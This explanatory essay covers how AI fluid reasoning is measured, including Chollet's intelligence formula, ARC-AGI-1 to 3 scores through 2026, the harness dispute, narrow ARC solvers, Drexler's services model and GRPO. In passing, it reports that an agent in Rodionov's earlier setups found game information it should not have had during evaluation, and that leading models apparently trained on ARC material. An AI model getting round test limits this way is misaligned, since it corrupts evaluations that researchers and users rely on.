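Every model tested gave worse answers when distractors were present. The distractors also made the models write more, which used more compute.

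The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors. Comparing answers to the same question controls for question difficulty, but a model that has already gone wrong may write more as it works through misleading material. In that case, cutting the reasoning short would reduce computation without correcting the answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to set the length of the reasoning themselves, not just sort answers by it.

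The reversal on MuSiQue and TauBench-Retail is still surprising, because longer reasoning normally goes with better answers on these tasks. *Lost in the Noise* appeared in January 2026, so it tested models developed in 2025 or earlier, and the effect may be weaker or absent in newer models.

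## Fluid intelligence and how it is measured

In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the use of knowledge and procedures a person has already learned. To solve a truly unfamiliar problem, a person may have to work out which rules apply and what would count as an answer, whereas even in a test with distractors the question is given.

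Cattell's student John Horn illustrated the difference between fluid and crystallized intelligence with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear a shoe. Half of the others are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who learned algebra at school can write x for the number of one-legged patients and find that x + ½(100 − x) × 2 equals 100 whatever x is. A child who has never learned algebra might solve it with little help from schooling, by noticing that half the two-legged patients wear two shoes and half wear none. That averages one shoe each, the same as for the one-legged patients, so there are 100 shoes.

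Fluid intelligence peaks in early adulthood and then slowly declines, while crystallized intelligence usually grows or holds steady until about 65.

Psychologists often measure fluid intelligence with Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each item is a grid of drawings with one missing. In an easy item, the shape might change from row to row and the shading from column to column, and the test-taker picks the drawing that fits both patterns. The test requires no reading or knowledge of school subjects, so differences in education should matter less than they do in a vocabulary test.

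A matrix test works as intended only if the people taking it have had little practice. Someone who had practised on thousands of matrices would know the usual patterns and could score well from memory. Few people do this, but a computer program can easily be trained on millions of puzzles, so its score is much harder to interpret.

### Skill and the practice behind it

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet argued that skill at a task is not intelligence, because developers can get any level of skill they like by supplying enough practice or building in enough knowledge. For example, AlphaZero practiced on 44 million games of chess, and Stockfish can use a built-in endgame tablebase. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns knowledge and practice into skill at new tasks.

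Two programs could learn the same card game and each win 70% of their games against the same opponent, even if one practiced for 50 games and the other for 5 million. If the rules then changed so that low cards beat high ones, and the programs learned as they did before, the first would be competent again after a few dozen games, while the second would need millions. You could not predict this difference from their equal scores on the original game.

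The comparison is fair only if the programs started with the same knowledge. If a programmer had given the first one a strategy for similar card games, its 50 games would be much less impressive.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet turned this idea into a formula for the intelligence of a system over a chosen range of tasks:

I = average over tasks T of [ ω θ Σ p_C × GD / (P + E) ]

For each task, θ is the skill level that counts as good enough, and ω is the task's weight. A curriculum C is a course of training that would bring the system to that level, and p_C is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula.

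Chollet measures the three terms in the central fraction, generalization difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E), against the shortest computer program that performs the task at the required level. Each term is a share or multiple of that program's length.

Generalization difficulty (GD) is the share of the program that the system's initial knowledge and the best short solution to the training examples don't explain. It is zero if a solution to the training examples also solves the test, and close to 1 if the training examples provide little information about the test.

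P, the priors, is the share that the system's initial state already supplies.

Experience, E, is the relevant information the system receives during training, excluding what it already has. If the system fails to absorb an example, the same information counts again the next time it appears, so E can be greater than 1.

Suppose the shortest program for a task is 1,000 bits long. Two systems start with knowledge that supplies 100 of those bits, the training examples supply another 500, and the last 400 are new at test time. Then P is 0.1 and GD is 0.4 for both. The first system absorbs everything at once, so its E is 0.5. The second has to receive the same information 20 times, so its E is 10. If both reach the required skill, the fractions are

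0.4 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.67 and 0.4 / (0.1 + 10) = 0.04

The first system counts as about 17 times as intelligent on this task, although the two are equally skilled.

Nobody can apply the formula to a real system exactly, because no general method exists for finding the length of the shortest program. The formula also leaves out computation, time and energy. But it suggests how to design a test. New tasks keep the generalization difficulty high, a small number of examples keeps experience low, and tasks that need only very basic knowledge keep priors comparable.

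Chollet also ranked systems by how far they generalize. A noughts-and-crosses program that stores the right move for every position does not generalize at all. A cat detector that works on new photographs shows local generalization, since it handles new cases of a single known task. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would show broad generalization, which covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet thought only living things could do this.

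The photographs used to test the cat detector may be new to the detector but not to its developer, who could have chosen its training to suit them. Chollet therefore distinguishes tasks that are new to the system from tasks that are also new to its developer. A test that uses tasks new to the developer has to be kept secret from the developer.

### The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks

Chollet published a test of this kind, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), with his 2019 paper. Its tasks are before-and-after grid puzzles like those in ARCANA, which borrowed the format. Every task has its own rule. A simple one might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The rules draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, ideas that nearly all people share, such as that objects persist and that some shapes are symmetrical.

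ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format, but its tasks usually combine several rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second. The foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by Chollet, now runs the benchmarks and an annual competition.

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for years. The winning entry in the 2020 competition scored 20%, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) puts the best result at about 34% in early 2024, although developers had made language models more than 10,000 times larger in the meantime. The best score in the 2024 competition was 55.5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function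 increase in AI capabilities". He also said that OpenAI had trained the model on the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks.

ARC-AGI-2 stayed difficult for a much shorter time than ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize (2025) reported that, at the benchmark's launch, language models without a reasoning stage scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits. In December 2025, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

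Some of this improvement may come from practice on similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent new grid puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, a supposedly new puzzle may be close to several the model has seen. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this has happened with leading models, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC uses these colours for these numbers, but the prompt contained only the numbers and did not mention ARC.

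This is good evidence that Gemini's training included ARC material. It doesn't show that the model had seen the secret test tasks, or how much of its score came from familiarity with the format.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and can use some of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it.

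Each game has several levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and conventions such as green for "go". To check that new games were not just variations on old ones, they asked whether one program could solve two games and still be less than half as long as two separate solutions.

Twenty-five of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private: the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet, so there is a small risk that they leak. The last 55 are for the competition and are more closely guarded. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

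A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system completes it in a actions, the level score is

S = (h / a)²

up to a maximum of 115%. Suppose a person needs 10 actions.

| Actions the system takes | Level score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

The last row is only a calculation, because official runs stop once the system has used five times the human median number of actions. A system that has not finished a level by then scores zero on it. Thinking does not count as an action, so there is no limit on how long a system can reason between moves.

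Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, and the game score cannot exceed the total weight of the completed levels. A system that plays the first three levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A system that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people scores only 25%. The benchmark score is the average of the game scores, not the percentage of games or levels solved.

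### Scores on ARC-AGI-3

The best models scored below 1% in March 2026 and close to 100% in September. The table gives results on the semi-private games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
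| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions. The two September results for GPT-6 Astra differ only in the harness and the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches the run with the Provider Adapter. The scores near 100% from October and November probably come from a similar setup, so they should not be compared with the 62.7% score.

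High scores on the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles don't guarantee a high score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize reports 72.44% for Sonnet and 2.55% for Inkling, though different harnesses might explain part of this gap. Several other models released in October 2026 also scored below 6% on the games.

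ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra took fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This figure must come from the runs with the Provider Adapter, since a system that efficient on nearly every level would have averaged more than 62.7%.

Astra also wrote itself notes about each game. It described the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning its moves. One such rule might be that a block slides until it hits a wall. Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July. It translated tasks into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

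The model's notes are better evidence of fluid reasoning than its score alone, because a player who can state a rule can apply it on a later level with a different layout. The notes don't prove that the model used them to choose its moves. Altering a rule in the notes would test this, by showing whether the model's play changes to match.

### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI had objected to the official harness before Astra came out. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

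A person in this position would have to work out the plan again before every move, from only a list of moves and a few scribbled remarks. OpenAI therefore tried two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises a conversation that gets too long instead of cutting off the beginning. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

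ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness so that it could compare all models under the same conditions and measure the models rather than the ingenuity of the people who write software for them. Its early tests had shown how much such software can distort a result. With a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed on three other games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

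The Duke result is a good reason to distrust a harness that people designed for these games, but only a weak reason to object to retained reasoning, because keeping a model's own thoughts gives it no hints about any game. Chollet largely accepted this point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports him saying that general settings are acceptable if they were not developed for the benchmark and are available to all users. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable if they report the settings and costs clearly.

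ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between turns and uses compaction. Astra scored higher and cost less with the Provider Adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
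| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |

More reasoning helped a great deal with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. Retained reasoning cannot easily explain this result, because the model should have little private reasoning to retain at that setting. Compaction or a better record of the game may explain much of the adapter's high score.

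So OpenAI was right that the official harness hid ability, at least in its own models. But the harness does not explain most of the improvement between those models, since the score under the standard setup rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra in two months. The widely repeated comparison of 7.8% with 99.9% mixes the two setups, as The Next Web points out.

### How good is the human baseline?

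ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. This means that each game was solved completely by at least two people, usually out of about ten who tried. It doesn't mean that an ordinary person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another.

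The average person also scores below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the same play records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. If that is right, Astra probably did better than the average tester even with the Standard harness, because its 62.7% came from harder games. OpenAI has an interest in the comparison, but the play records are public, so others can check the estimate.

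Critics also objected that the testers were not typical. They were members of the public in San Francisco who received about $130 for coming to a testing centre, plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize did not select them for any special skill, but people who volunteer for such sessions may like puzzles more than most. ARC Prize also excluded the sessions of some testers who hurried through the games with little effort.

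At first, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's number of actions. This standard was demanding and rewarded luck. On at least one level, a player who made an unlucky first choice could not match the best score, however well they played afterwards. ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player who completed the level. It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would not lower an otherwise excellent result so much. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

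Even the new baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck. On the last level of a game that only two people finished, the baseline depends on those two players. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-3 therefore means roughly the efficiency of a typical successful player, which is higher than most people achieve across all the games.

These objections would have helped defend a model that scored 40%, but they matter less for one that scores nearly 100%, because a less demanding baseline would only make its result look better.

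ARC Prize gives people and models the same instructions, but people see the grid as a picture, whereas models receive it as text. This probably makes the games harder for models, although Opus 4.6 could play at least one of them well from text with the Duke harness.

### Solvers built only for ARC

Several systems that can do only ARC puzzles score well above zero on ARC, although they should score about zero if it measured only general fluid intelligence.

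*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVARC, from a team at Nvidia, won the 2025 competition with 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. NVARC cost about $0.20 per task. It is a small language model, with 4 billion parameters, that its developers trained on large numbers of computer-generated puzzles. It also trains briefly on each new task's examples before answering, a method called test-time training. About six months earlier, ordinary language models many times its size had scored 0% on the same benchmark.

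*Less is More*, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which runs an even smaller network repeatedly to improve its answer. The paper won the competition's first prize for papers, according to ARC Prize.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network that searches for a short program to reproduce the example grids. It starts with candidate programs, then keeps and modifies the promising ones. It decides what to try using hand-written detectors for the kinds of patterns that core knowledge covers. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, with 30 seconds of processor time for each, at a cost of $0.000035.

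Case and Danger compare this with the 12.6% scored by the third-placed entry in the 2025 competition. That entry was tested on private tasks, while anyone can study the public ones, so the comparison may favour AlexNot. Together, AlexNot and NVARC scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, which suggests that they solve partly different puzzles.

A narrow system also did fairly well in an early trial of ARC-AGI-3. StochasticGoose, a small image-processing network trained by reinforcement learning, learned to predict which actions would change the screen, so it could avoid useless actions and explore faster. It completed 18 levels and won a 2025 preview competition with a score of 12.58% on three hidden games. It still relied mostly on chance to find a winning combination, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* reports that some of the preview games were too easy to solve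 by random search. For the full benchmark, the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but they were somewhat more lenient with the introductory levels.

Much of each solver's score comes from what its developers supplied in advance. In Chollet's formula, NVARC's generated puzzles count as experience and AlexNot's pattern detectors count as priors. Both systems can still handle rules that are new to them, so they do more than retrieve stored answers. DeepMind's AdA similarly learned new tasks quickly, but only in its own simulated world.

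A narrow system can therefore have some fluid reasoning within one format, but none of these solvers could use it to plan a journey or learn draughts. Case and Danger also made a separate version of AlexNot that finds equations in scientific and business data. This shows that the method is more general than the puzzle solver, much as AlphaZero's training method is more general than its chess player.

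### What a high score leaves open

Astra is a general-purpose model, and no one has reported that OpenAI built it for these games. But its score cannot show how it became good at them, because ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes in a new game and not the system's prior knowledge. Those actions are only one part of the experience in Chollet's formula. Two models that needed the same number of actions would get the same score, even if one had trained on a million similar games and the other on none.

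OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether Astra trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Its July post on GPT-5.6 Sol discusses memory settings but not training on similar games. OpenAI did disclose that o3 trained on public ARC puzzles, so its silence about later models does not show whether they had similar training. ARC Prize tries to discount any gain from training aimed at its benchmark, but it tests commercial models through the companies' own servers and cannot inspect their training.

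The secrecy and variety of the private games limit what such training could achieve. Look-alike games could teach a model to test each key, watch for a counter on the edge of the screen and expect the second level to add something new, but the model would still have to discover the rules of each private game. A leak of the semi-private games could explain more, but there is no public evidence of one, and ARC Prize considers the risk small.

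To measure how much practice on similar games contributed to a model's score, a company could train one copy of the model with those games and one without, then test both on the private set. If the copy trained without them did nearly as well, its general training would have been enough to reach nearly the same score. A simpler check would be to give the finished model unfamiliar tasks that look nothing like grid games.

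Using few actions is also different from being efficient in other ways, such as cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $20 per game, including the bonus, so people would still be ahead if efficiency were measured by cost, at least for now. ARC Prize chose to measure actions because they can be counted the same way for people and machines, and because each action carries a risk in games where a player can lose.

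ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and ARC-AGI-3 tests only one family of skills. This caution seems right, because the benchmark is better for finding a gap between models and people than for proving that none remains. Scores below 1% from every leading model were strong evidence that the models lacked something people have. A score of 100% shows that this particular gap has closed for the best models, but not whether they would learn as quickly from a conversation, a workshop or a month in a new job.

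A benchmark on which the leading models still do poorly would help to locate any remaining gap. ARCANA, the test of far analogies in coloured grids, was harder for models from late 2025 than for undergraduates, but the latest models may do better. Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation, but ARC Prize had released no official material about it when they wrote.

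## Whether narrow modules can be combined into a flexible system

The ARC solvers AlexNot and NVARC scored higher together than either did alone, but the combined system could still solve only ARC puzzles. Adding a translator, a route planner and a draughts program would produce a system that can do four tasks. Some researchers think a large enough collection of such parts could amount to general intelligence. Others expect such a collection to fail on any task its designers had not planned for.

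### Services that build services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that people could get the benefits of general AI from many bounded services. Each service does a defined job, such as translating a document or recognising speech, for a user or another program. Some services coordinate others, and some build new ones. If no existing service can do a task, a development service interprets the request, asks for clarification, suggests a design, and builds and tests it. The collection is general because it can keep extending itself, even if each service does only one job.

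Drexler called this comprehensive AI services. In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in "artificial general intelligence". He avoided the latter term because people take it to mean an agent, and in his model agents are only one kind of product.

Drexler argues that people can automate AI research because advances in AI will let them automate all human tasks bit by bit, and AI research consists of human tasks. That includes the work of building new services. The conclusion follows, but he introduces the first premise as a hypothesis, and it assumes most of what is in dispute here. His list of jobs for the development services also includes modelling human concerns and interpreting human requests, which are hardly narrow tasks.

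### Jobs with too few trials

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo contrasted training a system on each task it needs to do with training it on some tasks and relying on it to generalize to others. He expected training on each task to work well where there is plenty of data, but not for jobs like chief executive, which offer too few trials.

If it takes five years to find out whether a chief executive's strategy worked, a thousand companies would produce 10,000 results in 50 years, and the economy would keep changing during that time. By contrast, AlphaZero learned chess from millions of games, all under the same rules.

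Drexler points out that AI systems can pool their experience, as when the developer of a self-driving car learns from millions of miles of driving a day. Pooling helps a lot with driving, because cars repeatedly encounter similar junctions, but much less with running a company, because one firm's merger may be a poor guide to another firm's price war.

A defender of services could also divide the chief executive's job into tasks. There is plenty of data for forecasting sales, checking contracts and planning deliveries, but someone still has to decide which of these matters this week and whether the real problem is something else. Drexler expects senior people to keep making such strategic decisions themselves, using AI systems to suggest options. Companies may well want to work that way, but a person would then be supplying the flexibility.

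### A request that falls between two modules

The same difficulty arises in more ordinary jobs. A small hotel, for example, might use two modules. One translates messages between German and English, and the other reads the arrival date in a message and moves the reservation if that date differs from the one booked.

A family has booked a room for the night of 3 May. They write in German that their flight is late and they will arrive at half past midnight on 4 May. The translation module translates the message correctly, but the booking module treats 4 May as a new arrival date, moves the reservation to that night and offers the room for 3 May to someone else. The family has no room when they arrive, even though both modules worked as designed.

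To prevent this, a routing component has to detect a late arrival before the booking module acts. It has to take into account that hotels sell nights rather than dates, and that people want a bed after a late flight. If the hotel locks its front door at eleven, the component also has to infer that somebody should leave out a key, which neither module can arrange.

Fodor's argument that any fact can turn out to matter also applies to hotel bookings. A programmer could add a rule that arrivals before 6 a.m. belong to the previous night. But suppose a guest who has booked the night of 4 May writes that she lands at 5 a.m. that day and would like to leave her bags. Under the rule, she would be booked and charged for the night of 3 May as well. The right response depends on her original booking, her flight and her request, and the next message may call for other facts.

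With enough old guest messages, a developer could train a router to send each of a hotel's new messages to the right module. The router would probably handle late arrivals, which are common. But the old messages would contain few requests like help hiding an engagement ring in a dessert, so the router would have to generalize from other knowledge. The modules can stay narrow only if the router has this broader knowledge or a person handles the unusual requests.

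Drexler suggests routing tasks without a central planner. A network represents tasks and services as points in a high-dimensional space and sends each task to nearby services. A new kind of task can go to a service that develops services. This could make the search fast, but the network still has to place the family's message near "late arrival", not "change of date". Letting the modules compete for the message, as in global workspace theory, would require each module to estimate its own relevance correctly. Both methods need the same knowledge about hotels and travellers.

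### A general model as one of the parts

Drexler makes the good point in reply that a system with a bounded task can still have broad knowledge. A translation service takes in a text, returns a translation and stops, yet it might translate better if it knew a great deal about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. A router could likewise choose a service using everything a general-purpose model knows, return its choice and stop.

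The reply supports Drexler's main claim, that broad ability need not take the form of a single agent pursuing its own plans. It doesn't show that narrow modules can be combined into a flexible system, because the router, though it does only one job, draws on too much knowledge from far outside that job to be a narrow module.

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that after four years his model of AI development fitted reality "quite well", although language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. Both points seem right, since companies offer translation, programming help and document search as separate services, but one general-purpose model can now provide all three.

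### What a harness adds to a general model

Researchers can use ARC-AGI-3 to test how much the parts contribute, because several teams have built elaborate harnesses for its games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the chipmaker Nvidia. A single general-purpose model plays each game and writes Python code as it goes. Its instructions are to build a world model, a program that predicts what the game will do next.

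One function in the program reduces the screen to a few important facts, such as where the player is and whether a door is open. Another predicts how an action will change those facts. The agent compares each prediction with what happens and corrects the program after a mismatch. Once the program is reliable, the agent can search it for a winning sequence without using any real moves. A separate memory system stores the agent's notes and retrieves related ones before each turn.

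With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the 25 public games, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's own test. Furgale and colleagues call the difference a harness effect but warn that the comparison is only indicative because the two tests had different budgets. OpenAI's two memory settings had already raised the score to 38.3% without any world model, so roughly a third of the improvement may come from keeping the model's earlier reasoning.

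The Nvidia team's tests with GPT-5.5 are more informative about what each part contributes. The complete agent scored 50.2%. It scored 38.4% when plain text files replaced the memory system, and 41.7% when simpler instructions about testing hypotheses replaced the world model. Both parts seem to have helped, although the team ran each version only once per game. Switching the complete agent from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol added 34.9 points, more than those two differences combined.

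An earlier Nvidia system, DreamTeam, had held the best published score. It divided the work among six specialised agents, which were general models with different role instructions. The newer harness replaced them with one agent and a 50-line set of instructions, and dividing the work turned out to be unnecessary.

### Taking the parts away

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, removed such parts more systematically. He compared four versions of an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. In every version, one Codex agent did all the substantive work, and the surrounding software only sent prompts and restarted failed levels.

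The text version had to keep a written description of how the game worked. The program version also had to maintain a working simulation and a planner. The simplifying version was regularly instructed to replace special cases with general rules. The checking version added ready-made templates, along with programs that replayed every recorded move in the simulation and reported any incorrect cell.

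| Average score on the public games, % | Text | Program | Simplifying | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The model and its reasoning effort mattered more than the design of the agent. All four versions of the agent improved with the newer model and with more effort, and their average score rose from 34.4% to 72.5%. With the same model and effort, the best and worst versions were only 5 to 14 points apart. GPT-5.5 scored lower when it had to maintain a simulation, perhaps because the extra work took effort away from the game.

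The checking version came first in every row, so its tools probably do help, but it used about two to three times as much computation as the text version, measured in tokens weighted by price. Each version played each game only once per setting, so the small differences are unreliable. At the strongest setting, the checking version scored under 5% on one game that it had played perfectly at a weaker setting.

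Rodionov then tested the text and checking versions with GPT-5.6 Sol, which allows a rough comparison with the other setups for that model.

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games, % |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3 |
| OpenAI's two memory settings | 38.3 |
| Nvidia's agent with world model and memory | 85.1 |
| Codex, text version, maximum effort | 96.0 |
| Codex, checking version, maximum effort | 98.8 |

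The table shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete the levels without being required to simulate, simplify or check. The text version completed all 183 and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. At slightly lower effort, it left five levels unsolved, while the checking version solved them all. Nvidia's agent had a two-hour limit, whereas half of Rodionov's runs took more than four hours, so the table does not show that Codex is the better harness.

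Codex could write and run Python at any point, even in the text version, so it could make a small program for one problem and then discard it. This is much like Drexler's service that builds services, except that a general-purpose model does the building.

### A designed part that helped

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) makes a stronger case for designed parts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on the public games on its own and 78.4% when used in their system. The system has a world model written in Python, a description in ordinary language and a statistical component that suggests what to explore.

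The statistical component counts what happens when the agent applies an action to a type of object. If there are m possible effects and the agent has seen effect e in C of n trials, the estimated probability of e is

q(e) = (1 + C) / (m + n)

The component then calculates how uncertain the outcome is:

η = H(q) / log m

H is the entropy, which is highest when every effect is equally likely, so η is at most 1. Suppose clicking a blue square can either change its colour or do nothing. If all six clicks so far changed the colour, the probabilities are 7/8 and 1/8, and η is about 0.54. If three changed it and three did nothing, both probabilities are 1/2 and η is 1. The system treats these games as deterministic, so mixed results mean it has missed some condition, such as the colour of the neighbouring square. It looks for a feature that separates the two outcomes and directs the agent to test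 what remains unclear.

Without this component, the score fell to 58.2% and the number of completed games fell from 20 to 12. The agent often got stuck repeating familiar actions and never discovered something it needed. Random exploration was not an adequate substitute. Courtis and colleagues have shown that a simple, specialised component can make a general model noticeably more flexible. But the component can only count effects by type of object, and Opus writes and revises the code that identifies objects and their types. Without that code, the counts would be useless in a new game.

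### Whether the games were familiar

All these harness results come from the same 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after the games, so their training data may have included material about the games. Rodionov hid the games' names and blocked web searches because his earlier, less secure setups had let an agent find information it should not have had. Nvidia's team also disguised the games and found no leaks. These precautions prevent an agent from looking up a solution during play, but not from recognising a game that appeared in its training data.

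Memorized solutions alone are an unlikely explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 scored badly on the same games in simpler setups. The designers' familiarity with the games is harder to rule out, because a team that develops a harness on public games will tend to keep the parts that work there, even if it writes no rules for a particular game. Such parts can carry over unevenly. The Duke University harness raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

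The semi-private games provide better evidence. GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100% on them with the Provider Adapter, which has no ready-made simulator or component that directs exploration. Astra's training may have included similar games, but it did not need specialised parts to play these. Nobody appears to have reported a comparable score for a system made only of narrow modules.

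## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

These harnesses rely mostly on the general-purpose model. Researchers compare such models before and after reinforcement learning to find out how much of their ability comes from it.

### Learning from a group of answers

Much of the published research uses a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or something close to it. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, say eight, and a program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The method then compares each reward with the average for the group:

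A_i = (r_i − average of r) / standard deviation of r

Training makes the words of an answer more likely if the answer's A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. If two of the eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, and each correct answer gets an A of +1.73 while each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, its A is +2.65, so a rare success has more influence on training.

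If all eight answers are wrong, the average is 0, every A is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. It also learns nothing if all eight are right. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group is useful. If the model has a success rate of p and writes G independent answers, the chance of getting both right and wrong ones is

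q = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If the model's success rate is 50%, more than 99% of groups of eight answers are useful. If it is 0.1%, only about 0.8% of groups are useful, and the model would write about 1,000 answers, on average, for each success.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. The usual score is pass@1, the share it gets right in one attempt. If a model has a success rate of p on a problem, its chance of solving that problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

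Suppose a test has two problems, and training raises the model's success rate on one of them but lowers it on the other.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Pass@1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| Pass@8 | 51% | 50% |
| Pass@128 | 86% | 50% |

Before training, the model is almost certain to solve problem A within 128 attempts and has a 72% chance of solving B, so the average is 86%. Training nearly triples the ordinary score, but the model can no longer solve B.

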